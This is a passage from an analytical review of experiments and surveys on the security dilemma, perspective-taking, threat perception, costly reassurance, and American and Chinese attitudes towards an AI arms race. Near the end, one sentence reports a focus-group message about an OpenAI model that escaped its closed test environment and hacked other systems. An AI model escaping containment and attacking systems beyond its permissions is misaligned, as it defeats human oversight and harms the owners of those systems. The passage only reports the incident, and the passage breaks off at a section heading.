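People worry for different reasons, so there was no single right answer. Landau-Wells condensed the nine ratings into three dimensions, plotted the answers of everyone who had rated their issue at 50 or above, and drew a boundary around those points. She counted a guess as accurate if it fell inside the boundary, because a worried person could plausibly have given that answer. She also generated 500 sets of random answers to see how well someone would do without trying.

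| Share of guesses that were accurate | Climate change | Illegal immigration |
|---|---|---|
| **Guessers who also saw the issue as dangerous** | 86% | 80% |
| **Guessers who did not** | 59% | 60% |

The figures in the bottom row are no better than chance. On immigration, 237 of the 500 random sets beat the unworried guessers, and on climate change 105 did. But their wrong guesses were closer to the boundary than random ones would have been, which suggests they were trying but had the wrong picture of the people they were thinking about. People who shared the sense of danger had roughly two to three times the odds of guessing accurately, even after Landau-Wells controlled for party or ideology, so party loyalty does not explain the gap. Asking people to think first about the worried group's emotions did not significantly improve their guesses.

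In a security dilemma, people have to understand a fear they don't share. An American who thinks the US Navy is harmless has to work out why someone in China would fear it, and these participants did no better than chance at that kind of task. AI may be a partial exception. An American who fears losing control of AI might guess quite well why a Chinese citizen with the same fear wants limits on it, but could still fail to see why Beijing would feel threatened by American AI.

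The experiment was small for its design, with 839 people spread over eight versions, and participants were thinking about fellow Americans rather than an adversary. The task was also fairly easy. The worried people disagreed so much among themselves that the boundary included a wide range of answers, so even random guessing did well. A much narrower range of answers would match the views of one foreign leader.

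Landau-Wells offers a new way to read the earlier experiments, in which a person may respond sensibly to a rival they have imagined inaccurately. She also allows that a mistaken picture can lead to a good decision, which she calls "useful inaccuracy". The warmer feelings in Casler and Groves's experiment could be an example.

### American and Chinese errors

Abbe argues that Americans and Chinese tend to misunderstand each other in different ways. Americans make egocentric errors, assuming that other people see, know or want what they do, as when American policymakers imagine that China aims to become more like the United States. In her account, Chinese observers are better at setting aside their own viewpoint, but they see an adversary when they take the American one.

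The evidence for the American error comes mostly from laboratory tasks unrelated to politics. Besides the experiments in which people move objects around a grid, Abbe cites a study by Klaus Kessler and colleagues, who asked Scottish and Chinese participants to judge what a figure on a screen could see. The Chinese were faster and more accurate. The Scots answered more quickly when the figure's view was close to their own. In other experiments, Angela Leung and Dov Cohen had Americans tell stories about social situations. Those of European descent generally told them from their own point of view, while Asian Americans were more likely to take the point of view of a friend or stranger in the scene.

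It is doubtful how well this describes Americans thinking about China. Ames and colleagues found in their South China Sea study that people project their own minds mainly onto those they consider similar. American participants made more egocentric errors with a friend or partner than with a stranger, and Germans assumed more shared knowledge with people with German names than with people with Turkish names. Stereotyping may be the greater risk with foreigners. Shira Mor and colleagues found that American and British students overestimated how collectivist Chinese students were. American adults estimated Chinese values more accurately when the researchers encouraged a little more egocentrism by having them think about what they had in common with a Chinese student.

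The evidence for the Chinese error is weaker and comes largely from the 2016 experiment. The experiment with students in Zhejiang adds little, because the competitors they distrusted were also Chinese and Western participants reacted similarly. "Adversarial" may therefore describe what the Chinese public thought of the United States at a particular time, rather than a Chinese way of thinking.

Abbe acknowledges several weaknesses in the research behind her comparison. Researchers are more likely to publish a difference between cultures than a similarity, and the Chinese participants tend to be better educated than the general population. Many of the studies used Japanese, Korean or Singaporean participants instead of Chinese ones. One team that gave Americans and Chinese the same 12 cognitive tasks found very few differences. Analysts can use her two labels as warnings, but research has not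 yet established that they describe the two publics.

### Obama's officials and Iran

Advocates of empathy can point to a real conflict that eased between 2009 and 2016, when the United States and Iran moved from open hostility to an agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Baker interviewed 13 former Obama administration officials about relations with Iran in those years. He uses "empathy" to mean both imagining another person's view and considering what one's own country has done to produce it.

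The main obstacle was uranium enrichment, which can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. The Bush administration had insisted that Iran stop all enrichment before serious talks could start. Obama dropped that condition early on, and his officials gradually accepted in private that Iran would never give up enrichment entirely, because Iranians saw it as a matter of modernity and national pride. In March 2013, at a secret meeting in Oman, the American diplomat William Burns told the Iranians that the United States was willing to explore a limited programme. Burns later wrote that insisting on zero enrichment would have meant no agreement.

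The officials applied the same thinking to other issues. They considered what Iran's president could persuade people at home to accept. They would also have liked the deal to limit Iran's missiles, but understood that Iran valued them highly because it had fought a long war with Iraq and sanctions kept it from buying good aircraft.

Most accounts attribute the agreement to sanctions. Baker accepts that they played a part and describes his study as a "plausibility probe", a study that shows an explanation deserves further research without proving it. His evidence comes from officials describing their own insight, and he has no Iranian interviews to compare with it. Empathy is also hard to distinguish from ordinary bargaining experience. An official who had watched several rounds of talks fail could have concluded, without imagining anyone's feelings, that zero enrichment was hopeless. Still,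 Baker's account helps explain why Washington gave up its own central demand, which sanctions explain less well than they explain Iran's desire for a deal.

Empathy did not work quickly or last long. In 2009 Obama wrote to Iran's Supreme Leader that the United States was not trying to subvert his government, and he publicly used the country's full name, the Islamic Republic of Iran, but neither gesture overcame the mistrust. The agreement took effect in January 2016, and President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018. Baker concludes that a few leaders' empathy is fragile unless it becomes part of how their institutions work.

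### Whether a short exercise tests the same thing

A survey exercise tests only part of what Baker describes. The American officials had years to think and analysts to question, and they eventually met their opponents face to face, as the Canadians did in the simulated arms race. The officials also used what they understood to make an offer, which Baker counts as part of empathy because an adversary can't respond to a thought nobody communicates. Survey respondents have a few minutes, and nobody on the other side will hear their answers.

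Experimenters also give the exercise to people with no unusual inclination to see an adversary's point of view, whereas Baker thinks Obama and his second Secretary of State, John Kerry, had one before they took office. He doubts that less empathetic leaders would develop the ability in office.

But the brevity of the exercise probably doesn't fully explain the mixed results. Landau-Wells notes that in both the 2016 experiment and Casler and Groves's, people who habitually take others' perspectives generally showed the same pattern as people who were told to do so. If a lifelong habit and a brief instruction have similar effects, a longer exercise might not change much unless it also gave people new information.

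The survey is the closer comparison for judging what the two publics want. Few citizens will spend years studying the other country, but many might hear a speech or read an article that asks them to consider its point of view. The Iranian case is more relevant to diplomats negotiating over AI, although it has no comparison group to show what would have happened without the empathy.

### When perspective-taking has led to cooperation

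Perspective-taking has worked best when both sides could gain something specific, such as a treaty or a nuclear deal. Knowing the other side's culture does not make up for the lack of such a gain. When researchers paired East Asian and North American negotiators, those who took the other's cultural perspective won more for themselves but did not increase the total value for both sides.

It also helps if the other person is not a competitor. Adida, Lo and Platas (2018), in *Perspective taking can promote short-term inclusionary behavior toward Syrian refugees*, found a short-term benefit for a group that does not compete for power. Perspective-taking is less effective toward political opponents. Arceneaux and Vander Wielen (2025), in *An Open Mind or a Big Heart*, found scant evidence that it makes the typical partisan more empathetic. This fits Casler and Groves's finding that only people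 with weak party attachments changed their minds about the treaties. It is unknown whether China has a similar group.

Accurate information matters most when the two sides disagree about what is dangerous. Obama's officials could learn why enrichment and missiles mattered to Iran, while Landau-Wells's unworried participants had to guess at the other side's view.

The same person might therefore react differently to AI depending on when they consider the other country's view. Someone considering the other country's view of a proposed joint limit is in much the same position as Casler and Groves's respondents, but someone who has just heard about the rival's new military AI is closer to the Chinese and American respondents of 2016.

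## Can fear of the rival be reduced?

Unlike perspective-taking, some proposed remedies for the security dilemma rely on facts about the situation, such as trade between the two countries, that should make the rival's weapons less frightening. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) tested whether reminding people of such facts makes them less fearful.

### Four reminders

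Bell and Quek ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and mid-2023. The experiments were about how each public perceives threats from the other country, not about AI. Respondents had the perceptions that the security dilemma depends on, and none of the four reminders tested easily reduced them. Bell and Quek's summary gives no figures, so it is unclear whether the reminders had a small effect or none, and how much opinion changed between the two waves.

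Each reminder comes from a theory about what eases the dilemma. The objections in the last column are possible reasons the reminders failed, not findings.

| Reminder | Why it might reduce fear | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive weapons look different from offensive ones** | A rival that buys only defensive weapons is probably not planning an attack | Many weapons serve both purposes |
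| **The two economies depend on each other** | War would destroy trade that both countries need | Dependence also gives the rival a way to apply pressure |
| **Both countries have nuclear weapons** | Neither can conquer a country that can retaliate, so other shifts in strength matter less | Nuclear weapons are frightening in themselves |
| **The dilemma runs both ways** | The rival may be arming because it is afraid | This can sound like an excuse for the rival |

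The result favours pessimists about the security dilemma, such as Rosato, but the fact that ordinary people's fear is hard to reduce does not show that his structural explanation is right.

### What a failed reminder shows

A null result means researchers could not distinguish an effect from zero. The effect may still exist. Suppose 500 people read a reminder and 500 do not, and all then rate the threat from 0 to 10. If their answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 0.3 points. An estimate of zero would then rule out a fall of 1 point but not a fall of 0.2. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin would shrink to about 0.15, and the same estimate would also rule out a fall of 0.2.

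Even a very precise null result would show only that reminding people that the United States and China trade with each other and have nuclear weapons does not change their fear. The trade and the weapons could still affect it, because most respondents presumably knew about both already. If that knowledge was keeping their fear down, a reminder would change nothing, but they might become much more afraid if the trade stopped. A better test would give people information they did not have, or measure opinion before and after a real change.

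A short reminder may also be too little to counter years of news. A president who repeated the same point for months might have more effect, or might have less because half the country distrusts him. Still, the experiments are evidence against the hope that people will relax once someone explains the security dilemma to them, since the fourth reminder was roughly that explanation. The repeat in 2023 also makes it harder to blame the failure on one bad moment in US-China relations.

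People may be willing to cooperate with a rival they still fear, though. *Managing Nationalism*, a 2024 study by Samuel Chan and Quek, tested the arguments that the Chinese government uses to contain anti-foreign feeling. The arguments made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival in practice, though they did not always change how people felt about it. They worked less well on highly patriotic citizens, unless those citizens knew the government was trying to persuade them. A government might therefore win support for a limit on AI from people who still fear the other side.

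### Does strength make people feel safer?

If words do little, a country could try to calm its public by becoming stronger. Most theories of international relations imply that this should work. The realist Kenneth Waltz wrote that the more powerful "enjoy wider margins of safety". Pomeroy (2025) argues in *The Damocles Delusion* that feeling powerful instead makes people see more threats.

In his first experiment, in July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a hypothetical country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Everyone read that there was a 10 per cent chance the neighbour would eventually use its weapons against them. Half learned that their country was much more powerful than the neighbour and that an attack on its nuclear sites had a 90 per cent chance of success. The other half learned that the two countries were similar in power and that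 an attack had a 10 per cent chance of success, so no one imagined leading the weaker country.

The leaders of the strong country rated the neighbour 0.25 points more threatening on a scale from 0 to 10, and their support for attacking it was higher by about the same amount. Power had a larger effect on people who had agreed beforehand that other countries often have aggressive intentions towards China. Pomeroy interprets this as a sign that powerful people rely more on their existing beliefs.

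The American version, in May 2024, had 1,434 participants from the online panel Prolific. It added a weak country, whose attack would have only a 5 per cent chance of success. It also described the neighbour in more detail, as a non-democracy that was not an ally, traded little with the respondent's country and was half as wealthy. The neighbour was now only suspected of building a bomb, and its motives were unclear.

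| Statement or question | Scale | Strong country compared with weak |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour probably has aggressive intentions towards us | 7 points | +0.24 |
| Nearby countries will soon build nuclear weapons too | 7 points | +0.15 |
| Support for attacking the neighbour's sites | 10 points | +1.21 |
| Better to take risky military action now than face losses later | 7 points | +0.96 |
| The situation needs urgent attention | 7 points | +0.37 |

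The effects on perceived threat are small. A difference of 0.24 is about 4 per cent of the range of a seven-point scale. The effect on support for an attack is much larger, but it has a simpler explanation than psychology. Retaliation aside, an attack with a 90 per cent chance of success cuts the risk of a nuclear strike from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, while one with a 5 per cent chance cuts it only to 9.5 per cent. Even a calm leader would therefore find the first attack far more attractive.

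That explanation doesn't account for the rise in perceived threat, because the stated risk was the same for everyone. But respondents may have inferred more than the story stated. A weak country that builds a bomb beside a much stronger one probably has the stronger one in mind, so people in the stronger country could reasonably think its intentions concern them. A strong country also has more to lose, since the neighbour's bomb would cancel much of its advantage. Pomeroy fixed the stated risk at 10 per cent to prevent such inferences, but he could not rule them out.

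### From power to gut feeling

Pomeroy's explanation comes from the psychology of power. Susan Fiske proposed in the 1990s that bosses know less about their subordinates than the subordinates know about them, because people pay attention to whoever controls their fate. People with power can rely on hunches, stereotypes and what they already believed. Other psychologists gave people power at random and found that they became more distrustful of others. First guesses about a rival in international politics are seldom generous, so relying on them should make the rival look worse.

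To test this, Pomeroy measured intuitive thinking by combining respondents' answers about three things: willingness to take risks to avoid losses, urgency, and confidence in their own assessment of the threat. He estimated that this measure accounted for all of power's effect on perceived intentions and 77 per cent of its effect on support for an attack.

These estimates are less convincing than the experiment itself. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of success has good reason to agree that it is better to act now, so agreement may not reflect intuition. Respondents also gave their confidence after they had rated the threat, which makes it harder to argue that confidence caused the rating. However, Pomeroy reports that people who generally think more intuitively gave similar answers, which somewhat supports his interpretation.

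Experiments that manipulate intuition directly provide stronger evidence that it matters. In another experiment, Pomeroy put some Americans under time pressure while they considered a future crisis over Taiwan. Those who had to hurry were more likely to see China as a serious threat and to think it had aggressive intentions towards the United States.

Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer (2025), in *Shooting From the Hip*, used the same method to study decisions about force. They asked 1,253 American adults to imagine leading the United States while an unnamed challenger massed troops on a smaller country's border. The challenger had no nuclear weapons and was half as strong as the American forces in the region. One group had to choose between diplomacy and airstrikes within about 15 seconds, and took 7 seconds on average. The other had to wait at least 30 seconds and weigh the pros and cons before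 choosing. The estimated probability of choosing airstrikes was 28 per cent in the hurried group and 21 per cent in the slow one.

The hurried group was more hawkish, but nearly three-quarters of it still chose diplomacy. Because no group answered at its own pace, the experiment can't show whether haste made people more hawkish, careful thought made them less so, or both.

In a separate survey of 1,615 Americans by Rathbun and colleagues, people who said they trusted their hunches were more likely to believe that the United States must demonstrate resolve and that countries fall to aggressors like dominoes. How much people enjoyed hard thinking was not associated with these beliefs. This helps rule out the idea that the hurried respondents simply wanted revenge, because intuitive people also believed that firmness prevents aggression.

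Neither study by Rathbun and colleagues varied how powerful people felt. The studies support Pomeroy's claim that intuitive thinking makes people more hawkish, but the evidence that feeling powerful makes people think more intuitively comes from his own experiments and the psychology research he cites.

Careful thought also does not always lead to restraint, as the Chinese reaction to perspective-taking in 2016 showed. People who weigh the pros and cons of airstrikes have to think about the drawbacks, but thinking about a distrusted rival may remind them of its bad intentions.

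### Evidence beyond the experiments

Pomeroy looked for the same pattern among people closer to real decisions, reanalysing 2020 interviews with 245 members of the Russian elite, including officials, legislators, journalists and business people. Those who thought Russia had grown stronger and more influential under Putin were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. The pattern held after he accounted for membership of the ruling party. But party membership is a rough measure of loyalty, so the pattern may still reflect some people's acceptance of the official account of both Russia's revival and its enemies.

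He also analysed 142 million words of American foreign policy documents from the Cold War. Words for Soviet, Chinese and Viet Cong hostility appeared in contexts more like those of words for American strength than those of words for American weakness. This is partly to be expected, because many of the documents were plans for responding to threats. An official who writes about Soviet missiles is likely to go on to discuss what American forces can do about them.

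The results of earlier experiments conflict. Pomeroy cites one by David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero in which people on the stronger side perceived less military threat, as the standard theory predicts. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks found that the military balance had no effect on support for aggression, and Dustin Tingley found mixed effects of rising and declining power. Pomeroy's results cast doubt on the assumption that strength calms people, but they do not establish that it usually frightens them.

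### Reassurance that costs something

A country can also try to earn trust through its conduct. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that two countries with peaceful intentions can always earn each other's trust, however suspicious they are at first, by starting with cooperation on something of moderate importance and moving on to more important matters once each has seen how the other behaves. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this argument in a laboratory game at Purdue University with 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates.

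The computer paired players at random and privately told each one to play as either "benign" or "hostile". In the second round, benign players had the payoffs of a Stag Hunt and hostile players those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Own choice and partner's choice | Benign player earns | Hostile player earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| **Player defects, partner cooperates** | $0.67 | $1.00 |
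| **Both defect** | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| **Player cooperates, partner defects** | $0 | $0 |

The first round had the same structure, but its payoffs ranged from a fifth of these amounts to twice as much. Players knew only the chance that their partner was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. After seeing the partner's first move, they guessed the partner's type and then played the second round.

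The payoffs in cents illustrate Kydd's argument. Suppose trust is at its lowest level, benign players cooperate in the first round, hostile players defect, and everyone treats cooperation as proof of being benign. A hostile player who bluffs by cooperating then gains an average of 22 cents in the second round, because one partner in three will be fooled. The bluff loses money overall if the first round is played at full stakes, where it costs 33 cents, but makes money at a fifth of those stakes, where it costs only 7 cents.

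A benign player also gains 22 cents from being trusted, but gives up only 11 cents by cooperating in the first round at full stakes, so cooperation remains worthwhile until the stakes double. Between two-thirds of full stakes and twice full stakes, then, only benign players should cooperate, and the other player should believe that anyone who cooperates is benign.

The signals worked in the direction that Kydd predicted. Benign players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals when the first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85 per cent when the stakes were highest. Partners also trusted the signals more at the highest stakes. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

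However, pairs of benign players cooperated much less often than the theory predicts. In the second round, every such pair should have cooperated under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. The actual rate peaked at just over 40 per cent with all levels of trust combined, and at 54 per cent under high trust. Under low trust, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when the stakes were moderate. Initial trust mattered a great deal, although Kydd had argued that it need not.

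Excessive suspicion seems to explain part of the shortfall. When cooperating in the first round made sense, benign players defected 43 per cent of the time. After seeing their partner cooperate, those who had defected increased their trust less than those who had cooperated. They also identified their partner's type correctly less often, in 65 per cent of guesses against 79 per cent. Their caution cost them money. In one high-trust condition, cooperating first earned an average of 91 cents over the game, and defecting earned 65.

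Other players took the risk even though the game had the same structure and incentives for everyone, which is hard for Rosato's theory to explain. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people are more prone to worst-case thinking than others. If so, who holds office and whom they listen to could affect whether a conciliatory step succeeds.

Students playing for a dollar are in a very different position from two nuclear powers, and the game left out nationality. It probably made reassurance easier than it is in practice, because players knew the exact chance that their partner was benign, saw the partner's move with certainty and had no history of grievances. But players had only one earlier move to judge by, while governments can build a record over years.

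Bell and Quek's reminders gave respondents a reason to be less afraid, while the players saw someone give up a chance to exploit them. Making a sacrifice seems more promising than explaining, though the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison. The other side may also not understand what a sacrifice is meant to show. In Quek's 2016 deterrence experiments, players with more resolve were more likely to make a sacrifice to prove it, but their opponents did not back down as those players expected.

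### Would a secure lead in AI calm the country that had it?

None of these experiments was about AI, so what follows is inference. Advocates of speed often argue that a country well ahead in AI could slow down and make its systems safe without falling behind. The public would accept this slowdown only if the lead made people feel secure enough.

The Stag Hunt shows how that could happen. A country with a comfortable lead loses less if it alone holds back. In the earlier example, this lowered how likely rival restraint had to be for holding back to make sense, from two-thirds to one-half. A citizen who puts that likelihood at 60 per cent would therefore favour restraint only if their country had such a lead.

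If Pomeroy is right, the lead would also make this citizen more suspicious. The citizen would no longer prefer restraint if the estimate fell below 50 per cent, but the effects Pomeroy found on perceived intentions were small and do not suggest a fall that large. The extra safety could therefore easily outweigh the extra suspicion.

The larger effect in his American experiment is more worrying, since people were much more willing to try to stop the neighbour's programme when they had a good chance of succeeding. A country ahead in AI might likewise see an opportunity to make its lead permanent by racing on or obstructing its rival. If racing while the rival held back then promised more than mutual restraint, the Stag Hunt would become a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the lead had made restraint safer. The public could then oppose slowing down even if it was no more afraid than before.

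In Pomeroy's scenario, the lead is also under threat rather than secure, because the weaker neighbour is about to acquire, or might be developing, a weapon that would narrow the gap. His supplementary experiment on American power over time may be a closer comparison. Americans who read that their country had grown stronger over the past ten years were more likely to say it faced many security threats than those who read that it had declined.

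Researchers could test this by randomly telling respondents that their country is two years ahead of its rival in AI, level with it or two years behind. They would then ask separately how threatening the rival's programme is and whether their own country should slow down. They would also need to check that respondents believed what they were told, since people already have views about who leads. Running the same experiment in China would show whether a lead affects both publics alike. This matters because in 2016 Chinese respondents were more suspicious than American ones, although China was the weaker country.

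A leading country would at least be better placed to make the kind of sacrifice that worked in the laboratory. Publishing the results of a few safety tests might be too small a sacrifice to prove much, because a government planning to exploit its rival could do it too. Halting all frontier development might be more than even a well-intentioned government would risk. Delaying one important system, under inspection, could fall between the two. Inspection would have to give the rival the certainty that the computer gave each player at Purdue about what the other had done.

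## An early American experiment on arms-race messages

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported an early experiment that, unlike those described so far, was about AI. It took place in the United States in June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, and tested whether arguments about a race with China changed what Americans wanted their government to do. The answers are now dated, but current polls are hard to interpret for the same reasons.

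### Four texts and two questions

The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 6 and 14 June. It drew them from its own non-probability panel and matched them to the adult population on gender, age, race and education. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance.

All respondents first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, and that the United States and China were spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. The survey then randomly assigned them to four groups.

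| Group | Number | What they read next |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | 510 | Nothing more |
| **Nationalism** | 505 | Some military and technology leaders want far more government spending on AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a National Security Council official compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project and says China is on course for "getting there first". |
| **War risks** | 493 | In their hurry, both countries may deploy military AI that they can't fully understand or control, and an automated escalation could involve nuclear weapons. Elon Musk calls national competition over AI the "most likely cause of World War Three". |
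| **Common humanity** | 492 | The same warning, but with Stephen Hawking in place of Musk. He says AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but that well-managed AI could serve "the good of the world". |

Respondents then rated how much they agreed with two statements, shown in random order. One said that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other said that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

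### What the messages changed

The averages below follow from the published percentages. They count each "don't know" as the overall average, as Zhang and Dafoe did.

| Group | Invest more: agree | Disagree | Average | Cooperate: agree | Disagree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | 49% | 14% | 0.61 | 49% | 16% | 0.55 |
| **Nationalism** | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 46% | 19% | 0.46 |
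| **War risks** | 46% | 20% | 0.45 | 50% | 16% | 0.61 |
| **Common humanity** | 50% | 13% | 0.60 | 51% | 15% | 0.60 |

Only the war-risks message had a detectable effect, lowering average support for military investment by about 0.17 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14. No message detectably changed support for cooperation.

Zhang and Dafoe describe the one effect as a 27 per cent decrease, which makes it sound larger than it was. The percentage is relative to the control group's average, which is small only because the scale puts zero in the middle. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same answers would show a fall from 3.61 to 3.45, or less than 5 per cent. The share of people who agreed with more investment dropped by only 3 percentage points. Strong agreement fell from 23 to 18 per cent, and disagreement rose from 14 to 20 per cent.

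The effect could also be due to chance. The experiment tested three messages on two questions, making six comparisons. Even if no message had any effect, the chance of at least one comparison appearing significant could be as high as one in four. Zhang and Dafoe used a strict correction for multiple comparisons elsewhere in the survey, and this result would probably not be significant under it.

Another reason for caution is that the common-humanity message contained the same warning about war, word for word, and had almost no effect on support for investment. Musk's quotation blamed competition between nations, while Hawking's was about AI in general and ended hopefully. That may explain the difference, but one pair of quotations isn't enough to separate the effect of the wording from that of the speaker.

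The nationalist message did not raise support for military investment, and its estimated effect was slightly negative. This does not show that talk of a race has no effect, because the control group had also just read that a race was beginning. The experiment measured only what a longer argument adds to that information. If the information had already made people more willing to invest, the longer message had less room to raise support further. The cooperation statement also mentioned the dangers of a race, so everybody read a version of the warning before responding to the statement. The researchers would have needed a fifth group that read nothing about a race to measure the effect of the idea itself.

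### Agreeing to compete and to cooperate

Zhang and Dafoe concluded that communicating the dangers of an arms race requires explaining the policy trade-offs. They reasoned that many respondents did not see investing and cooperating as alternatives, so a warning about the race gave them little reason to give up either. They suggested testing newspaper opinion pieces or videos that explain how military investment makes cooperation less likely.

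The answers support the first part of this argument. Support for cooperating with China was almost unrelated to support for more military AI. The correlation across the whole sample was −0.05, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean that everyone who favoured one policy opposed the other.

It is less clear how many people favoured both cooperation and investment. Zhang and Dafoe write that 29 per cent of those who favoured cooperation also favoured investment, but the figure is more likely a share of all respondents. In that case, about three in five supporters of cooperation also wanted to invest more. If the figure did apply only to supporters of cooperation, about two-thirds of everyone else would have had to favour investment to reach the 48 per cent found in the whole sample, which would be a strong negative correlation between the two views.

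The second part of the argument, that explaining the trade-off would change opinion, remained untested because none of the four texts explained the trade-off. Figures from the Center for the Governance of AI, the Oxford group that published the survey, hint that it may be right. The correlation was −0.12 among people who had read the war-risks message and −0.06 in the control group. But with about 500 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

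People can also consistently hold both views, because a country can match a rival and still accept mutual limits. The wording made both statements easy to agree with. The investment statement gave research funding for universities as an example, and the cooperation statement mentioned common safety standards, which the United States could adopt without giving up much. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which pushes the correlation upwards and could have hidden a real conflict between the two policies.

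The same 2,000 Americans backed more military AI by three to one on the first question and cooperation with China by three to one on the second. A newspaper report based on either question alone would have been accurate but would have missed the support for the other policy.

One way to avoid this problem is a conjoint experiment, in which people must make trade-offs by choosing between policy packages whose features vary at random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method in seven countries, including the United States and China. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones, and the preference for international rules was stronger for military AI. The experiment did not test messages about an AI race.

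### Who was ahead, and where cooperation seemed likely

In another part of the 2018 survey, half the respondents rated American AI research against that of other industrialized countries, and the other half rated China's.

| Rating | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Best in the world** | 10% | 7% |
| **Above average** | 36% | 45% |
| **Average** | 26% | 17% |
| **Below average** | 5% | 4% |
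| **Don't know** | 23% | 27% |

Americans rated China slightly higher than the United States, by 0.08 points on a scale from 0 to 3, with a margin of error of about 0.06. Zhang and Dafoe thought Americans underestimated both countries, which led the world on almost any absolute measure. At one of the field's main conferences in 2017, 34 per cent of presenters had an American affiliation and 23 per cent a Chinese one. They also warned that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions. The ratings suggest that many readers already half believed the nationalist message, which may be another reason it had so little effect.

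Respondents also estimated the chance that the two countries could cooperate on particular problems. The average estimate was highest, at 48 per cent, for making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, and lowest, at 40 per cent, for stopping AI surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties. Preventing cyber attacks, banning lethal autonomous weapons and supporting people who lose their jobs to automation fell in between. Even the highest figure is well below the two-thirds chance of restraint that made holding back worthwhile in the Stag Hunt example, though the comparison is loose because respondents were judging whether cooperation was possible, not whether China would hold back.

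*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020), a later paper based on the same survey, reports that the public's worry about an AI arms race ranked in the middle of 13 AI problems, below data privacy, cyber attacks, surveillance and online manipulation. On average, respondents still saw a 60 per cent chance that the race would affect large numbers of Americans within ten years.

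### What has changed since 2018

The 2018 survey had to define AI and give a few examples before asking about it. Many Americans have now used AI products themselves, including Chinese ones. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in both main American app stores in January 2025. It also found that people more familiar with AI considered American leadership more important but were no more worried about China taking the lead. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that greater familiarity could make messages about America's opportunities more persuasive without doing the same for messages about the Chinese threat.

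The party politics of AI have also shifted. In 2018 Democrats were somewhat more supportive of developing AI than Republicans with similar income, education and other traits. By April 2026 Republican voters were more opposed to regulating AI than Democrats or independents, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In between, a Republican White House published an AI plan entitled *Winning the Race*. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that China now also comes up in domestic arguments about technology. Technology executives have promoted the race message too. A respondent who read the nationalist text today might recognise it as one side's argument and react to that side rather than to the argument.

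The war-risks message is also out of date. It introduced Musk as the head of a car company and a rocket company, but he now also runs an AI company, so his warning about competition would come from a competitor.

### Newer tests of race messages

No later study appears to have repeated this experiment's combination of random assignment, a message about a US-China AI race, and a question about whether to race. Several have one or two of these features.

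One candidate is *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a 2025 conference poster by Zu and a different Zhang. Zhang and Zu described a technology, either AI or electric vehicles, and asked respondents whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. They varied how advanced the technology was and which kind of country owned it. In a pilot with 199 Americans, average support for an advanced technology was 3.5 if it was domestic and 2.6 if it came from a competitor. The poster therefore concerns who may sell technology to Americans, and contains no message about a race. The planned Chinese survey would make it a parallel experiment, but the poster reports results only from the American pilot.

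In *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (Cheng, 2026), people randomly assigned to see signals of a "techno-nationalist threat" felt less positive about a foreign AI system. The sample was "domestic", and the study's examples of a hardware company under sanctions and a celebrated home-grown AI agent suggest that it was Chinese. The result doesn't show that the signals made people want their own government to speed up AI development.

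America's New Majority Project, a political polling project, asked the most relevant question but had no control group. At first, 19 per cent of Americans preferred policies that allowed rapid AI development and 66 per cent preferred limits. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33 per cent chose speed and 50 per cent chose limits. Some of that shift may have come from people guessing what the pollster wanted when they saw the question again. The shift is still far larger than any in the 2018 experiment, perhaps because people first answered before any mention of China and had to choose between speed and limits.

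If so, Zhang and Dafoe were right that a trade-off makes opinion easier to move, but opinion can move towards racing as well as away from it. Limits remained more popular even after the China message. Most voters in Change Research's April 2026 survey also chose stricter rules at the risk of losing the lead.

In July 2026 the research firm Engagious cited warnings from Musk and two other heads of AI companies in focus groups, and conservatives found them unconvincing. In August it replaced the quotations with an account of a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment and hacked other systems. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the change had a sizable persuasive effect. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, but the finding suggests that the 2018 warnings were weak partly because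 they were predictions by famous people. Some of the conservative men also worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

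## Support for AI weapons when a rival has them

The conservative men in Engagious' focus groups feared that China would carry on if the United States held back. People who reason this way may want a weapon mainly to match a rival that has it. The clearest evidence of this attitude towards AI comes from a survey of 3,128 American adults that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, between 25 April and 5 May 2025.

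### How a rival changes the answer

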